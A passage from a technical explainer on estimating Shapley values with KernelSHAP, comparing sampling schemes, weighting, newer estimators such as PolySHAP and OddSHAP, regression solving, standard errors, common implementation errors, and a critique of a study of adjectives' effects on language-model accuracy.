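The perfect score follows from the design, since a method without randomness gives the same answer every time. Ordinary KernelSHAP would get the same score with a fixed random seed. It matters more whether the repeated answer is good, and the main evidence on this is weak. Kelodjou and colleagues measured how well each surrogate matched the model on the coalitions used to fit it, and found that ST-SHAP did about as well as KernelSHAP or better. But ST-SHAP's coalitions differ from the full set or the empty coalition by only a few features, which often makes them easier to fit. On the dry beans, the match got worse as the budget grew, which Kelodjou and colleagues attribute to the more varied coalitions. Comparing the attributions with exact values is a better test, and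 they report that ST-SHAP did as well as KernelSHAP on it, with the details in an appendix.

A theoretical reason for caution is that the full regression counts each coalition size equally when comparing two features. If ST-SHAP completes only the smallest and largest sizes, it counts those equally and ignores the rest. In the example with 15 features, it ignores sizes 5 to 10, which hold 26% of the weight.

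Starting with the smallest and largest coalitions can fail badly on the voting model, because its only informative coalitions have size 5, which ST-SHAP reaches last. With a budget of 770, ST-SHAP evaluates every coalition of the other eight sizes, three quarters of the total, and gives each of the ten features an attribution of 0.1 in every run. The SHAP library's rule would enumerate sizes 1 to 3 and 7 to 9 and use the other 420 evaluations for a random sample of sizes 4 to 6. About a third of those draws would have size 5, enough to separate the useless feature from the others, though the exact attributions would vary between runs.

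This variation is useful because it gives the user an idea of the sampling error. The error from leaving out the middle sizes is the same every time, so repeating the explanation can't reveal it. ST-SHAP therefore seems best suited to models whose features interact mainly in pairs, for which the outer sizes are enough, or to cases where repeatability matters more than accuracy.

### The cost as the number of features grows

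Enumeration always helps with the sizes it covers, because it removes sampling error from their part of the regression and evaluates no coalition twice. But each further pair of sizes requires far more evaluations than the last and adds less weight. The table gives the cumulative number of coalitions after each pair and their share of the total weight.

| Features | Sizes 1 and M − 1 | With 2 and M − 2 | With 3 and M − 3 |
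|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 (36%) | 156 (56%) | 596 (71%) |
| 30 | 60 (26%) | 930 (40%) | 9,050 (49%) |
| 57 | 114 (22%) | 3,306 (33%) | 61,826 (41%) |
| 100 | 200 (20%) | 10,100 (29%) | 333,500 (36%) |

The row for 57 features matches a spam email data set in Kelodjou and colleagues' experiments. They did not complete sizes 3 and 54 because that would have brought the total to 61,826 coalitions, and even those hold only 41% of the weight.

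Each coalition has to be run through the model once for every background row. The documentation of *kernelshap* advises against evaluating all coalitions when there are more than ten features, and against degree 2 when there are more than 40. At 40 features, degree 2 means 1,640 coalitions, or 328,000 model inputs with 200 background rows. With a hundred features and the default budget, the SHAP library enumerates 200 coalitions and samples 2,048 at random to cover the remaining 80% of the weight.

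## Sampling the coalitions that remain

With 30 features and the default budget, 74% of the kernel's weight lies on coalitions that the SHAP library does not enumerate. KernelSHAP samples these at random, so its accuracy depends largely on how it draws and weights the sample.

The basic procedure, as Olsen and Jullum describe it, draws a coalition size s with probability proportional to 1/[s × (M − s)], then picks s of the M features at random. All draws have the same weight in the regression, so a coalition drawn three times counts three times. In the four-feature example, sizes 1 and 3 each have probability 4/11, and size 2 has probability 3/11.

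### Bias and variance

Shapley value estimates from a random sample can have bias, meaning their average over many runs differs from the true values, and variance, meaning they scatter from run to run.

The regression solution depends on two sets of averages, which KernelSHAP estimates from the same sampled coalitions. The first is how often each pair of features is present together, and the second combines the outputs with the features present. The solution multiplies the inverse of the first by the second. The expected value of this product is hard to calculate, so Covert and Lee could prove that the estimates approach the Shapley values as the sample grows, but not that they are unbiased.

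Covert and Lee's unbiased version computes the first set of averages exactly, because these averages do not depend on the model. With four features, for example, each feature is present in half of all draws on average, and any two are present together in 5/22 of them. The resulting estimates are correct on average for any sample size.

In practice it was much less accurate. Covert and Lee explained 100 predictions from each of four data sets and compared how many samples each method needed to reach the same accuracy. The table shows these sample counts relative to the best method, which is set to 1.

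| Method | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original KernelSHAP | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original KernelSHAP, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 256 samples on the census data, the original version had a variance of 0.0007, against 0.0208 for the unbiased one. The original version's squared bias was zero to four decimal places on all three data sets measured. The unbiased version's measured squared bias reached 0.0026, but this is just noise. Its variance in that case was 0.2561, and averaging 100 runs leaves about a hundredth of that, or 0.0026.

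The unbiased version is noisier partly because it is sensitive to the overall level of the outputs. Adding 1,000 to every output, including the empty coalition's, raises φ₀ by 1,000 in the original regression and leaves the attributions unchanged. The unbiased version multiplies the 1,000 by the difference between the sampled and exact frequencies, which adds noise to every attribution. It also has sampling error for purely additive models, for which the original regression is exact.

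### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Paired sampling evaluates each sampled coalition S together with its complement, the set of all features not in S. In Covert and Lee's tests, it reduced the number of samples the original KernelSHAP needed by a factor of 9 on average. They do not specify whether a pair counts as one sample or two. If it counts as one, the number of model evaluations fell by a factor of 4.5 on average.

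Pairing works because the Shapley value depends only on differences between the outputs of complementary coalitions. In the Shapley formula, the coefficient of v(S) for a feature in S is 1/[s × C(M, s)], and the coefficient of v(complement of S) has the same size and the opposite sign. Each attribution is therefore a weighted sum of the differences v(S) − v(complement of S), so anything that raises both outputs by the same amount cancels out.

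When each sampled coalition is paired with its complement, the sum of their two values doesn't affect the attributions, just as in the regression over all coalitions. The two constraints fix the sum of the surrogate's outputs for the pair at v(∅) + f(x), whatever the attributions are, so the fit can adjust only the difference between the outputs. Without pairing, the sum of the values also affects the attributions, and its effect depends on which coalitions are sampled.

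In the earlier model that adds 12 only if B and C are both present, each of them has a Shapley value of 6. With these values, the surrogate predicts 6 both for B alone and for its complement, A, C and D, while the model outputs 0 for each. Both predictions are too high by 6, so their difference is correct. The difference is also correct for every other pair, so no paired sample can move the attributions of B and C away from 6.

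This is why paired KernelSHAP is exact when features interact at most in pairs, as Mayer and Wüthrich proved. The sample must contain enough pairs of coalitions to determine the attributions. Each pair supplies one equation, and M − 1 attributions are free, so at least M − 1 pairs are necessary. With 30 features, 29 well-chosen pairs (58 evaluations) are enough for such a model, in addition to the empty coalition and the full set.

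A bonus for three features does not cancel in this way, but pairing still helps. In the running example, suppose we evaluate all coalitions of sizes 1 and 3 and sample one complementary pair of size 2, such as {A, B} and {C, D}. With that pair, the regression gives A 2.4, B 5.4, and C and D 3.6 each. A's Shapley value is 3. The regression gives A 2.4 whichever pair we draw, and 2.79 whichever two of the three pairs we draw. When we drew three coalitions of size 2 without pairing, in the previous section, A could get anything from 0 to 6.

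The SHAP library pairs most of its samples, but Olsen and Jullum found that version 0.46.0 does not pair coalitions of the middle size, M/2, when M is even. They could not tell whether this was intentional. Pairing those coalitions too gave clearly more accurate results in their tests with 10 and 20 features. The change makes no difference when M is odd.

Pairing can also raise the variance of Covert and Lee's unbiased version of KernelSHAP, contrary to their statement that it lowers the variance of every attribution for any value function. Suppose a model with three or more features outputs 1 if A is present and −1 if not. The complement of any coalition then has the opposite output, and the two produce identical estimates. For the same number of evaluations, pairing leaves half as many independent estimates and doubles the variance.

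Li and colleagues give the correct condition for the unbiased version. Pairing is guaranteed to help if the outputs of complementary coalitions have a positive product on average. Predicted probabilities are never negative, so pairing cannot make the estimates worse for a classifier that outputs them. Pairing also removes the effect of the overall output level, which probably explains why it cut the number of samples the unbiased version needed on the German credit data by a factor of 41.

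### Fixed weights instead of repeat counts

Weighting a coalition by how many times it was drawn adds avoidable noise. With ten features and 100 draws, one single-feature coalition may be drawn once and another five times, even though the kernel gives both the same weight.

Olsen and Jullum replace each count with its expected value, given that the coalition came up at least once. If p is the probability of drawing a coalition and L is the number of draws, the weight is

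L × p / [1 − (1 − p)^L]

The numerator is the expected number of times the coalition is drawn, and the denominator is the probability that it is drawn at least once. With pairing, each of the L/2 draws produces a given pair with probability 2p, so the denominator becomes 1 − (1 − 2p)^(L/2). All sampled coalitions of the same size now have the same weight.

For ten features and 100 unpaired draws, the formula gives a weight of 2.28 to a sampled coalition of size 1 and 1.01 to one of size 5. Their kernel weights differ by a factor of 70. Applying that factor here would be wrong because the sample contains nearly all coalitions of size 1 but few of size 5, and each of those few has to represent many others. Olsen and Jullum found that plain kernel weights performed poorly on sampled coalitions unless the sample included almost every coalition.

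They tested their weights in three settings, all with the conditional value function:

| Model | Features | Predictions explained | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on simulated data | 10 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Linear model on simulated data | 20 | 250 | 150 |
| Random forest on red wine quality | 11 | 99 | 500 |

In each setting, they computed the Shapley values from all coalitions and measured the estimates' average absolute error against them. The best method combined the SHAP library's enumeration, pairing at every size, and the fixed weights. To reach the same accuracy, it needed 5% to 50% fewer coalitions than the SHAP library's procedure, 25% to 50% fewer than paired sampling without enumeration, and 50% to 95% fewer than plain sampling.

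On the wine data, it took roughly 800 of the 2,048 coalitions to reduce the average error to about 0.003, compared with an average attribution magnitude of about 0.04. For three predictions that Olsen and Jullum examined individually, 100 to 200 coalitions gave values close to the exact ones.

The saving is likely to shrink as the number of features grows, because repeats become rare. With 100 features and the default budget, about 250 draws go to the 9,900 coalitions of sizes 2 and 98, and only about three of these draws are repeats. When few coalitions repeat, nearly all the counts are 1, and so are the fixed weights. The tests went up to 20 features. Applying the formula adds no overhead, so there is little reason not to use it.

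### Drawing every size equally often

Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, samples coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores, which makes all sizes equally likely. It weights each sampled coalition by 1/[s × (M − s)] so that, on average, coalitions still count in proportion to their kernel weights.

The method comes with a guarantee, which Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, restate and extend to surrogates with interaction terms. For the linear surrogate, take a number of samples proportional to

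M × log(M/δ) + M/(ε × δ)

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total weighted squared difference between the surrogate and the model over all coalitions is at most 1 + ε times its minimum. The number of samples grows slightly faster than the number of features, while the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature.

The guarantee applies to the fit, and what it implies for the attributions depends on the model. In the running example, the smallest possible total is 90. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee allows a total of 99, which is the total for a fit that gives 6 to A and 3 to each of the others. A's attribution could therefore be twice its Shapley value. In general, the squared errors of the attributions add up to at most ε × M/(M − 1) times the smallest total, so the guarantee is strong for models that are close to additive but weakens as interactions grow.

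### Adding interaction terms to the surrogate

The smallest possible total is large when a linear surrogate cannot represent the model well. PolySHAP reduces this source of error by adding products of features to the surrogate, such as z_B × z_C, which is 1 only if both features are present. After fitting, it divides the coefficient of each product equally among the features in it:

Shapley value of i = coefficient of i + Σ (coefficient of T) / (number of features in T)

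The sum covers every product T that includes feature i. In the running example, a surrogate with products of up to three features matches the model exactly, with a coefficient of 3 for A and 12 for the product of B, C and D. B's Shapley value is its equal share of the second coefficient, 12/3 = 4.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this conversion gives the exact Shapley values whenever the regression includes all coalitions, whichever products are added. This holds because a least-squares fit is a projection onto the set of functions the surrogate can represent. Projecting onto a larger set and then onto the linear functions inside it gives the same result as projecting onto the linear functions directly. The products affect the result only when the regression uses a sample of coalitions, because they absorb variation that would otherwise distort the linear coefficients.

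They also prove that, when the sample is paired, ordinary KernelSHAP returns exactly the same attributions as the larger regression that includes products of two features. This extends Mayer and Wüthrich's result because it holds for every model, including those with more complicated interactions. Paired KernelSHAP therefore gets the benefit of all two-feature terms without estimating their coefficients, of which there would be 435 with 30 features.

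Products of three features are therefore the first that can improve on paired KernelSHAP, but there are many of them. A surrogate with all products of up to three features has 575 coefficients for 15 features, 4,525 for 30, and 171,801 for 101. The fit has a unique solution only if the budget exceeds the number of coefficients.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 value functions with 8 to 101 features, explaining 30 instances of each with budgets of up to 20,000 evaluations. With paired sampling, the third-order version was the most accurate method on five tabular data sets with 8 to 30 features. With 60 or more features, they could include only a small fraction of the three-feature products, and the gains were modest.

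### Fitting only the part that matters

OddSHAP, the method that Fumagalli and colleagues propose in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, reduces the number of terms by leaving out those that cannot affect the result. It splits the value function into two parts:

odd part of v(S) = [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2

even part of v(S) = [v(S) + v(complement of S)] / 2

The Shapley values depend only on the odd part, for the reason given above for pairing. The products in PolySHAP mix the odd and even parts, so OddSHAP uses different terms. For each set of features T, it has a term that equals 1 if the coalition contains an even number of the features in T, and −1 if it contains an odd number. Replacing a coalition with its complement flips the sign of this term if T has an odd number of features and leaves it unchanged otherwise. OddSHAP can therefore drop every term for which T has an even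 number of features.

This also answers a question from the PolySHAP paper. With paired sampling, going from products of up to three features to products of up to four does not change the attributions, and the same is true of every step from an odd maximum to the next even one.

There are still too many odd terms to fit them all. OddSHAP fits boosted decision trees to the sampled outputs, uses them to find the largest odd terms, and runs the regression on those terms and the individual features. It allows about one coefficient for every ten evaluations. If there are fewer than ten evaluations per feature, it returns the Shapley values of the trees instead.

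The next table shows mean squared errors from the OddSHAP paper, at budgets of about 100 evaluations per feature. Each row is scaled so that Leverage SHAP's error is 1. RegressionMSR, from Witter and colleagues, also fits boosted trees to the sampled outputs, then corrects the trees' Shapley values by sampling the differences between the trees' predictions and the model's outputs.

| Model or data | Features | Evaluations | Permutation sampling | PolySHAP, third order | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
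|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 14 | 1,440 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Real estate | 15 | 1,722 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer | 16 | 1,705 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| Synthetic (IL60) | 60 | 5,521 | 5.0 | – | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Synthetic (CG60) | 60 | 5,521 | 5.6 | – | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| NHANES, health | 79 | 5,864 | 5.6 | – | 0.39 | 0.09 |
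| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 3.6 | – | 0.75 | 0.17 |

OddSHAP had a lower error than Leverage SHAP in every row. At a budget of 10,000, its error was 6 to 62 times smaller, except on the real estate data, where the improvement was even larger. Using too many terms caused overfitting and made the results worse again.

The comparison favours methods built on trees, because all the models except the two neural networks were boosted trees. On the neural networks, OddSHAP reduced the error by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.7, and RegressionMSR did better. Another method tested, which assumes that at most four features interact at once, beat OddSHAP on the cancer data but had about 20 times Leverage SHAP's error on DistilBERT. Interactions among many features therefore seem to matter more in neural networks than in tree models, and a short list of odd terms captures less of them.

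### Subtracting a function with known Shapley values

RegressionMSR's correction is a control variate. Suppose a function h resembles v and has known Shapley values. We can estimate the Shapley values of v − h from the sample and add those of h. If h is close to v, the differences are small and so is the sampling error. The result stays correct on average even if h is a poor match, provided h does not depend on the coalitions used for the correction.

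Li and colleagues' method, Adalina, applies this idea to the unbiased version of KernelSHAP. With their sampling rule, the variance depends on the model almost entirely through the average squared output of the sampled coalitions. Adalina therefore shrinks the outputs by subtracting a function whose Shapley values are all zero, so nothing needs to be added back. It chooses this function during sampling, from the same evaluations.

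A constant is the simplest function of this kind. In the running example, the average squared output under Li and colleagues' sampling rule is 17.1. Subtracting 2.55 from every output lowers that average to 10.6 and reduces the variance by 38%. Pairing alone would reduce the variance by 37%.

Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of evaluations needed, which grows in proportion to the number of features. For 100 features and outputs between −1 and 1, about 1.2 million evaluations are enough to keep the total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) below 0.1 with 95% probability. For ten features, the same formula gives about 72,000, although there are only 1,024 coalitions. The bound holds even for the least favourable value function, so it is a poor guide to how many evaluations a typical model needs.

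Adalina's practical advantage is that its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of features. KernelSHAP's regression stores a table with a row and a column for every feature. The table is small for 100 features, but for 100,000 it has 10 billion entries and takes up about 80 gigabytes. There can be that many features when the "features" are a model's training examples and the goal is to measure how much each contributed to the model's performance.

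### Comparison with permutation sampling

The older alternative to regression applies the definition of the Shapley value to a random sample of feature orders. Its estimates are unbiased, always add up to f(x) − v(∅), and don't require solving a system of equations.

The weakness of permutation sampling is that each evaluation affects the attributions of at most two features, the one that has just joined the coalition and the one that joins next, whereas every evaluation in KernelSHAP affects all of them. This probably accounts for much of the gap in the table above, where permutation sampling had 3.4 to 16 times the error of Leverage SHAP for the same number of evaluations.

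Sampling orders is still better for some features. In the running example, A adds 3 in every order, so a single order gives its exact Shapley value, while a regression on only some of the coalitions can get it wrong. B, C and D need more orders, because what they add depends on the order.

Permutation sampling has its own form of pairing, which runs each order forwards and then backwards. The coalitions in the second run are the complements of those in the first. A bonus for two features goes to one of them in the forward run and to the other in the reverse run, so each gets half on average. One order and its reverse therefore give exact results when features interact at most in pairs. The two runs take 2(M − 1) evaluations, the same number as the smallest sufficient sample for paired KernelSHAP.

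### Choosing a method by the number of features

With up to about 11 features, evaluating every coalition usually makes sense. Sampling is worthwhile only if each evaluation takes a great deal of computation, for example because it requires estimating a conditional distribution or retraining the model. Olsen and Jullum's method reached satisfactory accuracy with about 100 to 500 of the 1,024 coalitions in their ten-feature tests.

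Between 12 and about 30 features, a good default is to enumerate the outer sizes and sample the rest in pairs with fixed weights. This method is simple, its regression has only one coefficient per feature, and it is exact for interactions of two features. Third-order PolySHAP can be far more accurate at the lower end of this range, where a budget of 2,000 is several times the number of coefficients. At 20 features it has 1,350 coefficients, about two-thirds of that budget. OddSHAP avoids this limit by choosing which terms to include, and its advantage is likely to be greatest for tree models.

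With 60 or more features, the choice of method depends mostly on the budget per feature. Below about ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP cannot run its regression, and a paired linear fit such as Leverage SHAP is safer because it at least approaches the Shapley values as the sample grows. An image with 784 pixels is below this threshold at the SHAP library's default budget of 3,616. With 100 evaluations per feature, OddSHAP was the most accurate method in all four tests of this size. Its running time grows with the cube of the budget unless one caps the number of terms, as Fumagalli and colleagues recommend for larger budgets. With tens of thousands of features, Adalina and permutation sampling are more practical because neither has to store or solve a regression.

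## Solving the regression and checking the result

KernelSHAP's last step is to solve the weighted regression. This takes little computation, but libraries differ in how they impose the constraints, whether they drop features and whether they report an error estimate.

### Two ways to impose the constraints

The first constraint sets φ₀ to v(∅), so we can subtract v(∅) from every output and leave φ₀ out. The second fixes the sum of the attributions, which lets us eliminate one of them. In the four-feature example, where A adds 3 and B, C and D jointly add 12, D's attribution is 15 minus the other three. Substituting this into the surrogate gives an ordinary regression with three unknowns:

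v(S) − 15z_D ≈ φ_A(z_A − z_D) + φ_B(z_B − z_D) + φ_C(z_C − z_D)

For the coalition of B, C and D, the left side is 12 − 15 = −3. On the right, the first difference is −1 and the others are zero, so this coalition pulls A's attribution towards 3. After the fit, D's attribution is 15 minus the sum of the other attributions. Eliminating a different feature gives the same result.

The other way is to keep all the unknowns and include the empty coalition and the full set as ordinary data points with a large weight c, so the constraints hold only approximately. In the example, with all coalitions included, each attribution is too low by 3/(8c + 2). This error is about 0.00004 when c = 10,000, the value used in a notebook in the SHAP documentation.

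The required size of c depends on the total weight of the other coalitions, which is 2.75 in the example. Captum uses c = 1,000,000 but gives every sampled coalition a weight of 1. With 1,000 samples, the error in the example would be about 0.0001, which is still negligible. A far larger c would cause rounding errors because the computer would be combining numbers of very different sizes. Eliminating a feature avoids both kinds of error.

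### The closed-form solution

Covert and Lee give the solution as a single formula. It needs a matrix G and a vector h, both computed from the evaluated coalitions with weights w that add up to 1:

G = Σ w × z zᵀ

h = Σ w × z × [v(S) − v(∅)]

The entry of G for features i and j is the weighted share of coalitions that contain both. The entry of h for feature i adds up the weighted outputs, measured from v(∅), of the coalitions that contain i. With u = G⁻¹h and r = G⁻¹1, where 1 is a vector of ones, the attributions are

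φ = u + r × [f(x) − v(∅) − sum of u] / (sum of r)

Here u is the best fit without the constraint on the sum, and the second term distributes the difference between the required sum and the sum of u. With all coalitions of the four-feature example, G has 1/2 on the diagonal and 5/22 elsewhere. The unconstrained fit gives 0.69 for A and 1.69 for each of the others, which add up to 5.77. This is 9.23 less than the required sum, so the second term adds 2.31 to each feature, which gives 3 for A and 4 for each of the others. When the coalitions are a random sample, the added amounts are usually unequal.

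The exact G can also be used to check an implementation. According to a comment in the R package's 2024 source code, *utils kernelshap*, the package's off-diagonal entries differ from Covert and Lee's. For four features, Covert and Lee's formula gives the correct value, 5/22 (0.227), while the code gives 0.233. The difference comes from the error in the package's kernel weights described earlier.

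The formula fails if G is singular, meaning that it has no inverse. This happens when the effects of some features can't be separated using the sampled coalitions. For example, if every sampled coalition contains both C and D or neither, the outputs determine only the sum of their attributions. The R package uses a pseudoinverse, a substitute that exists for every matrix, which would split that sum equally between C and D regardless of the model. The problem does not arise with the package's default settings, because the package then always evaluates every single-feature coalition.

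G can be singular even when the constrained problem has a unique solution. Suppose we evaluate only the coalitions {A}, {B} and {C}. D never appears, so G has a row of zeros, but we can still use the known total to eliminate D's attribution and solve for the rest. This gives 3, 0, 0 and 12 for A, B, C and D. These are the only attributions that match the three outputs and the total, but they are far from the Shapley values.

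A badly conditioned matrix is nearly singular, so small changes in the outputs cause large changes in the attributions. If only one of 1,000 sampled coalitions separates C from D, the difference between their attributions depends entirely on that coalition's output. The full regression is well conditioned. Even with 100 features, the exact G stretches some directions only about 420 times as much as others, which loses two or three of the roughly 16 digits that computers normally use. Bad conditioning therefore usually means that the sample is too small or too uneven. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a faster and more stable solver for version 0.44.0. A better solver reduces rounding errors but cannot supply information missing from the sample.

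### The optional penalty

Many users want an explanation that names only a few features. The SHAP library can produce one with the lasso, which LIME also uses. The lasso adds an L1 penalty, a multiple of the sum of the attributions' absolute values, to the quantity that the regression minimises. This sets small attributions to exactly zero. In the library's "debiased" lasso, the penalty is used only to select the features, and a second regression without it estimates their attributions.

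According to the SHAP documentation, the default since version 0.47.0 (March 2025) has been `num_features(10)`, which keeps the top ten features. The release notes list no later change up to version 0.52.0 (May 2026). The previous default, `auto`, applied a penalty only when the library had evaluated less than 20% of all coalitions. It chose the number of features with the Akaike information criterion, which balances better fit against using more features. With the default budget, this rule left explanations with up to 13 features unpenalised.

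The change was planned for version 0.29, according to a warning message preserved in an example by Contextual AI, but it did not arrive until 0.47.0. It was not listed in that version's release notes, so users who upgraded may have found their explanations changed without knowing why.

The new default can make an exact calculation wrong. Suppose a model has 11 features and each adds 1 to the output. The library evaluates all 2,046 coalitions, and every Shapley value is 1. If it keeps only ten features, their values must still add up to 11, so each gets 1.1 and the eleventh feature gets 0. In the four-feature example, if the library kept only B, C and D, each would get 5 and A would get 0. Setting the option `l1_reg` to 0 or False turns the penalty off, according to the Seldon documentation.

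The Shapley kernel gives a large weight to small coalitions, which are data points in which few features are present. This weighting does not make the explanation sparse. An explanation is sparse if few features have non-zero attributions.

### Standard errors and stopping rules

A standard error describes how much an attribution would typically vary if we drew a new sample of coalitions. The original KernelSHAP did not provide one. Covert and Lee estimate it by splitting the sample into batches of m coalitions and solving the regression separately for each batch. If the variance of an attribution across batches is V, its variance for the whole sample of n coalitions is about V × m/n. The standard error is the square root of that second variance, and an interval of about two standard errors on each side should contain the exact value 95% of the time.

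The calculation assumes that the variance is inversely proportional to the sample size. Covert and Lee could prove this only for their unbiased version, but the original version followed the same pattern in their tests on three data sets. Each batch must also be large enough for its regression to have a unique solution.

Their stopping rule ends sampling when the largest standard error falls below a fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions, and they suggest t = 0.01. Since the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, an early estimate of it can be used to predict how many samples will be needed. In their tests, these predictions started too high and became more accurate as sampling continued.

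The rule can require a very large number of draws when the attributions are similar. In the four-feature example, drawing n coalitions independently in proportion to the kernel gives a standard error of about 7.4/√n for A and 10.2/√n for each of the others, or 0.17 and 0.23 with 2,000 draws. The gap between the largest and smallest Shapley values is only 1, so the rule requires a standard error below 0.01. That takes about a million draws, although evaluating each of the 14 coalitions once gives the exact answer. If all features had equal Shapley values, sampling would hardly ever satisfy the rule. An absolute tolerance in the units of the model's output is often more sensible.

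Mayer and Watson (2025), in *Package ‘kernelshap’*, use the same rule with t = 0.005 and allow at most 100 rounds. For each explained row, their package returns the standard errors and indicates whether the estimates converged. It can stop after two rounds, when each standard error is based on only two estimates. For a single feature, there is about an 8% chance that these two estimates agree so closely by luck that the estimated standard error is less than a tenth of the true one. The rule reduces this risk by using the largest standard error across all features.

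Standard errors measure only the variation from randomly choosing coalitions, not errors from the background data, dropped features or incorrect weights.

### Applying the kernel twice

A common mistake is to draw coalitions in proportion to the Shapley kernel and then use the kernel again as the regression weight. A coalition with twice the kernel weight already appears twice as often in the sample, so applying the kernel again gives each coalition an effective weight of k(s)².

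For four features, the squared weights are 1/16 for each coalition of one or three features and 1/64 for each pair. The comparison of A with B should give equal weight to sizes 1, 2 and 3, but squaring changes the shares to 40%, 20% and 40%. A's gain over B is 3 at sizes 1 and 2 and −9 at size 3, so the weighted average is −1.8 instead of −1. With a total of 15, the estimates converge to 2.4 for A and 4.2 for each of the others, instead of 3 and 4.

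More samples only bring the estimates closer to these wrong values. The error grows with the number of features. With ten features, coalitions of sizes 1 and 9 account for 84% of each comparison instead of 22%. The voting model outputs 1 if at least five of the first nine features are present. The tenth feature has no effect on the output, but it gets 0.095, while each of the others gets 0.101.

Captum avoids the mistake, because it draws coalitions in proportion to the kernel and then gives every draw the same weight.

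Captum's default of 25 samples is a bigger problem. The first two samples are the full set and the empty coalition, so only 23 are random, which is too few to determine the attributions of 25 or more features. The documentation's text wrongly gives the default as 50.

Captum also has no step that enumerates coalitions, so the default is inaccurate even for very small problems and is best treated as a placeholder. In the four-feature example, 23 random draws give a standard error of roughly 1.5 for A, whose Shapley value is 3, and 2.1 for each of the others. The documentation's example uses 200 samples for 16 features and suggests grouping the inputs into fewer features.

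### One hundred adjectives and 200 coalitions

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how adjectives in a prompt affect the accuracy of five language models. The features were 100 common adjectives, and a coalition was the set of adjectives included in the prompt. The value function was 1 if the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly and 0 otherwise. For each of 285 questions, Malmqvist evaluated 200 coalitions and fitted a separate regression, which required 57,000 answers per model.

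Each regression therefore had about two outputs for each of its 99 free attributions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in half of the coalitions, regardless of which adjectives they contain. If we draw the coalitions in proportion to the kernel, each attribution has a standard error of at least 0.11, and probably 0.16 or more because a random sample this small is unbalanced. We can therefore learn almost nothing about a typical adjective from a single question.

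Averaging over the 285 questions greatly reduces the uncertainty. If every question were this uncertain, the standard error of an adjective's mean effect would be about 0.01, and if only one in ten were, it would be about 0.003. Malmqvist later reran the analysis with only five adjectives per model. With the original prompt wording, the mean effects were at most 0.002 in size for o3 and 0.008 for gpt-4o-mini, but reached 0.08 for llama-3-70b and 0.25 for deepseek-r1. The main experiment's budget is enough to detect effects as large as those for llama-3-70b and deepseek-r1, but probably not effects as small as those for o3.

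Malmqvist argues that 200 coalitions give estimates precise enough to find the most influential adjectives, since tests on the top ten for each model were all significant. This is weak support if the tests used the same absolute values as the ranking, because even pure noise has an absolute value above zero.

The ranking has the same weakness. For phi-3, the top ten adjectives account for 13.0% of the total absolute effect, which Malmqvist sees as a sign that a few words have a disproportionate influence. If all the adjectives were equally influential, ten of them would account for 10%. If all the attributions were noise of equal size, and only about one question in 15 were affected, the top ten would still account for about 13%. The 28.9% for llama-3-70b is harder to explain as noise.

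The rankings from a second set of questions had almost no correlation with those from the first (0.002 for phi-3 and 0.019 for llama-3-70b). Malmqvist concludes that the influential words depend on the task, but noise would produce the same result.

The study's code also includes an optional script for correcting outliers, with a default threshold of 1,000. When every output is 0 or 1, Shapley values must lie between −1 and 1, so an attribution of 1,000 would mean that the regression was nearly singular. The remedy is to evaluate more coalitions.

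Covert and Lee describe a better design for this kind of problem, which pairs each sampled coalition with a random case, here a question, and fits a single regression to all the results. This works because a feature's Shapley value for the average accuracy is the average of its Shapley values for the individual questions. The same 57,000 answers would then determine 99 free attributions in one regression, instead of 99 in each of 285 regressions.

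Sampling was unnecessary in the runs with five adjectives, because five adjectives have only 32 coalitions and the study used 100 samples per question. Evaluating each coalition three times would have taken 96 model answers and averaged out some of their randomness.

### Checks, in order

The regression forces the attributions to add up to the prediction, so checking the sum doesn't show whether they are accurate. The check can reveal a programming error, such as comparing attributions in log-odds with a prediction in probabilities. But every row of the following table is wrong even though it adds up to 15.

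| A | B, C and D, each | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 4.2 | Kernel used for both sampling and weighting |
| 2.625 | 4.125 | Weights divided twice by the number of coalitions of each size |
| 3.75 | 3.75 | All coalitions weighted equally |
| 4.5 | 3.5 | Kernel inverted |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | Pairs left out |
| 0 | 5 | A dropped by feature selection |

A useful first check is to compare the results with full enumeration on a small case, such as the four-feature example, where you can often tell the cause of an error from the wrong values. The SHAP notebook includes this comparison but uses a linear model, for which almost any weights give the right answer. A good test needs a model with a joint effect of at least three features.

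Small unexplained differences also deserve attention. The faulty weights in Mayer and Watson's package made exact KernelSHAP differ slightly from the exact method based on feature orders, but the manual for version 0.8.0 describes exact KernelSHAP as only an approximation of that method.

The next check is to repeat the explanation of the real prediction with new random seeds and the same background data. The standard deviation of an attribution across ten runs estimates the standard error of a single run to within about a quarter. If two features swap ranks between runs, each run samples too few coalitions to rank them. Agreement between runs doesn't show that the attributions are correct, because an error in the weights is the same in every run.

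Doubling the number of sampled coalitions should reduce the spread between runs by about 30% and leave the average attributions unchanged, apart from sampling error. If the averages shift by more than that, the smaller sample was biased or its regression was badly conditioned.

The fourth check is to replace the background data with another sample of rows. If the model's output has a standard deviation of 10 across rows, an average over 100 rows has a standard error of 1, and sampling more coalitions can't reduce it. When the attributions change more with the background data than with the seed, it is better to use extra model runs on more background rows than on more coalitions. Since version 0.52.0, the SHAP library has logged a message when it uses only part of the background data supplied.

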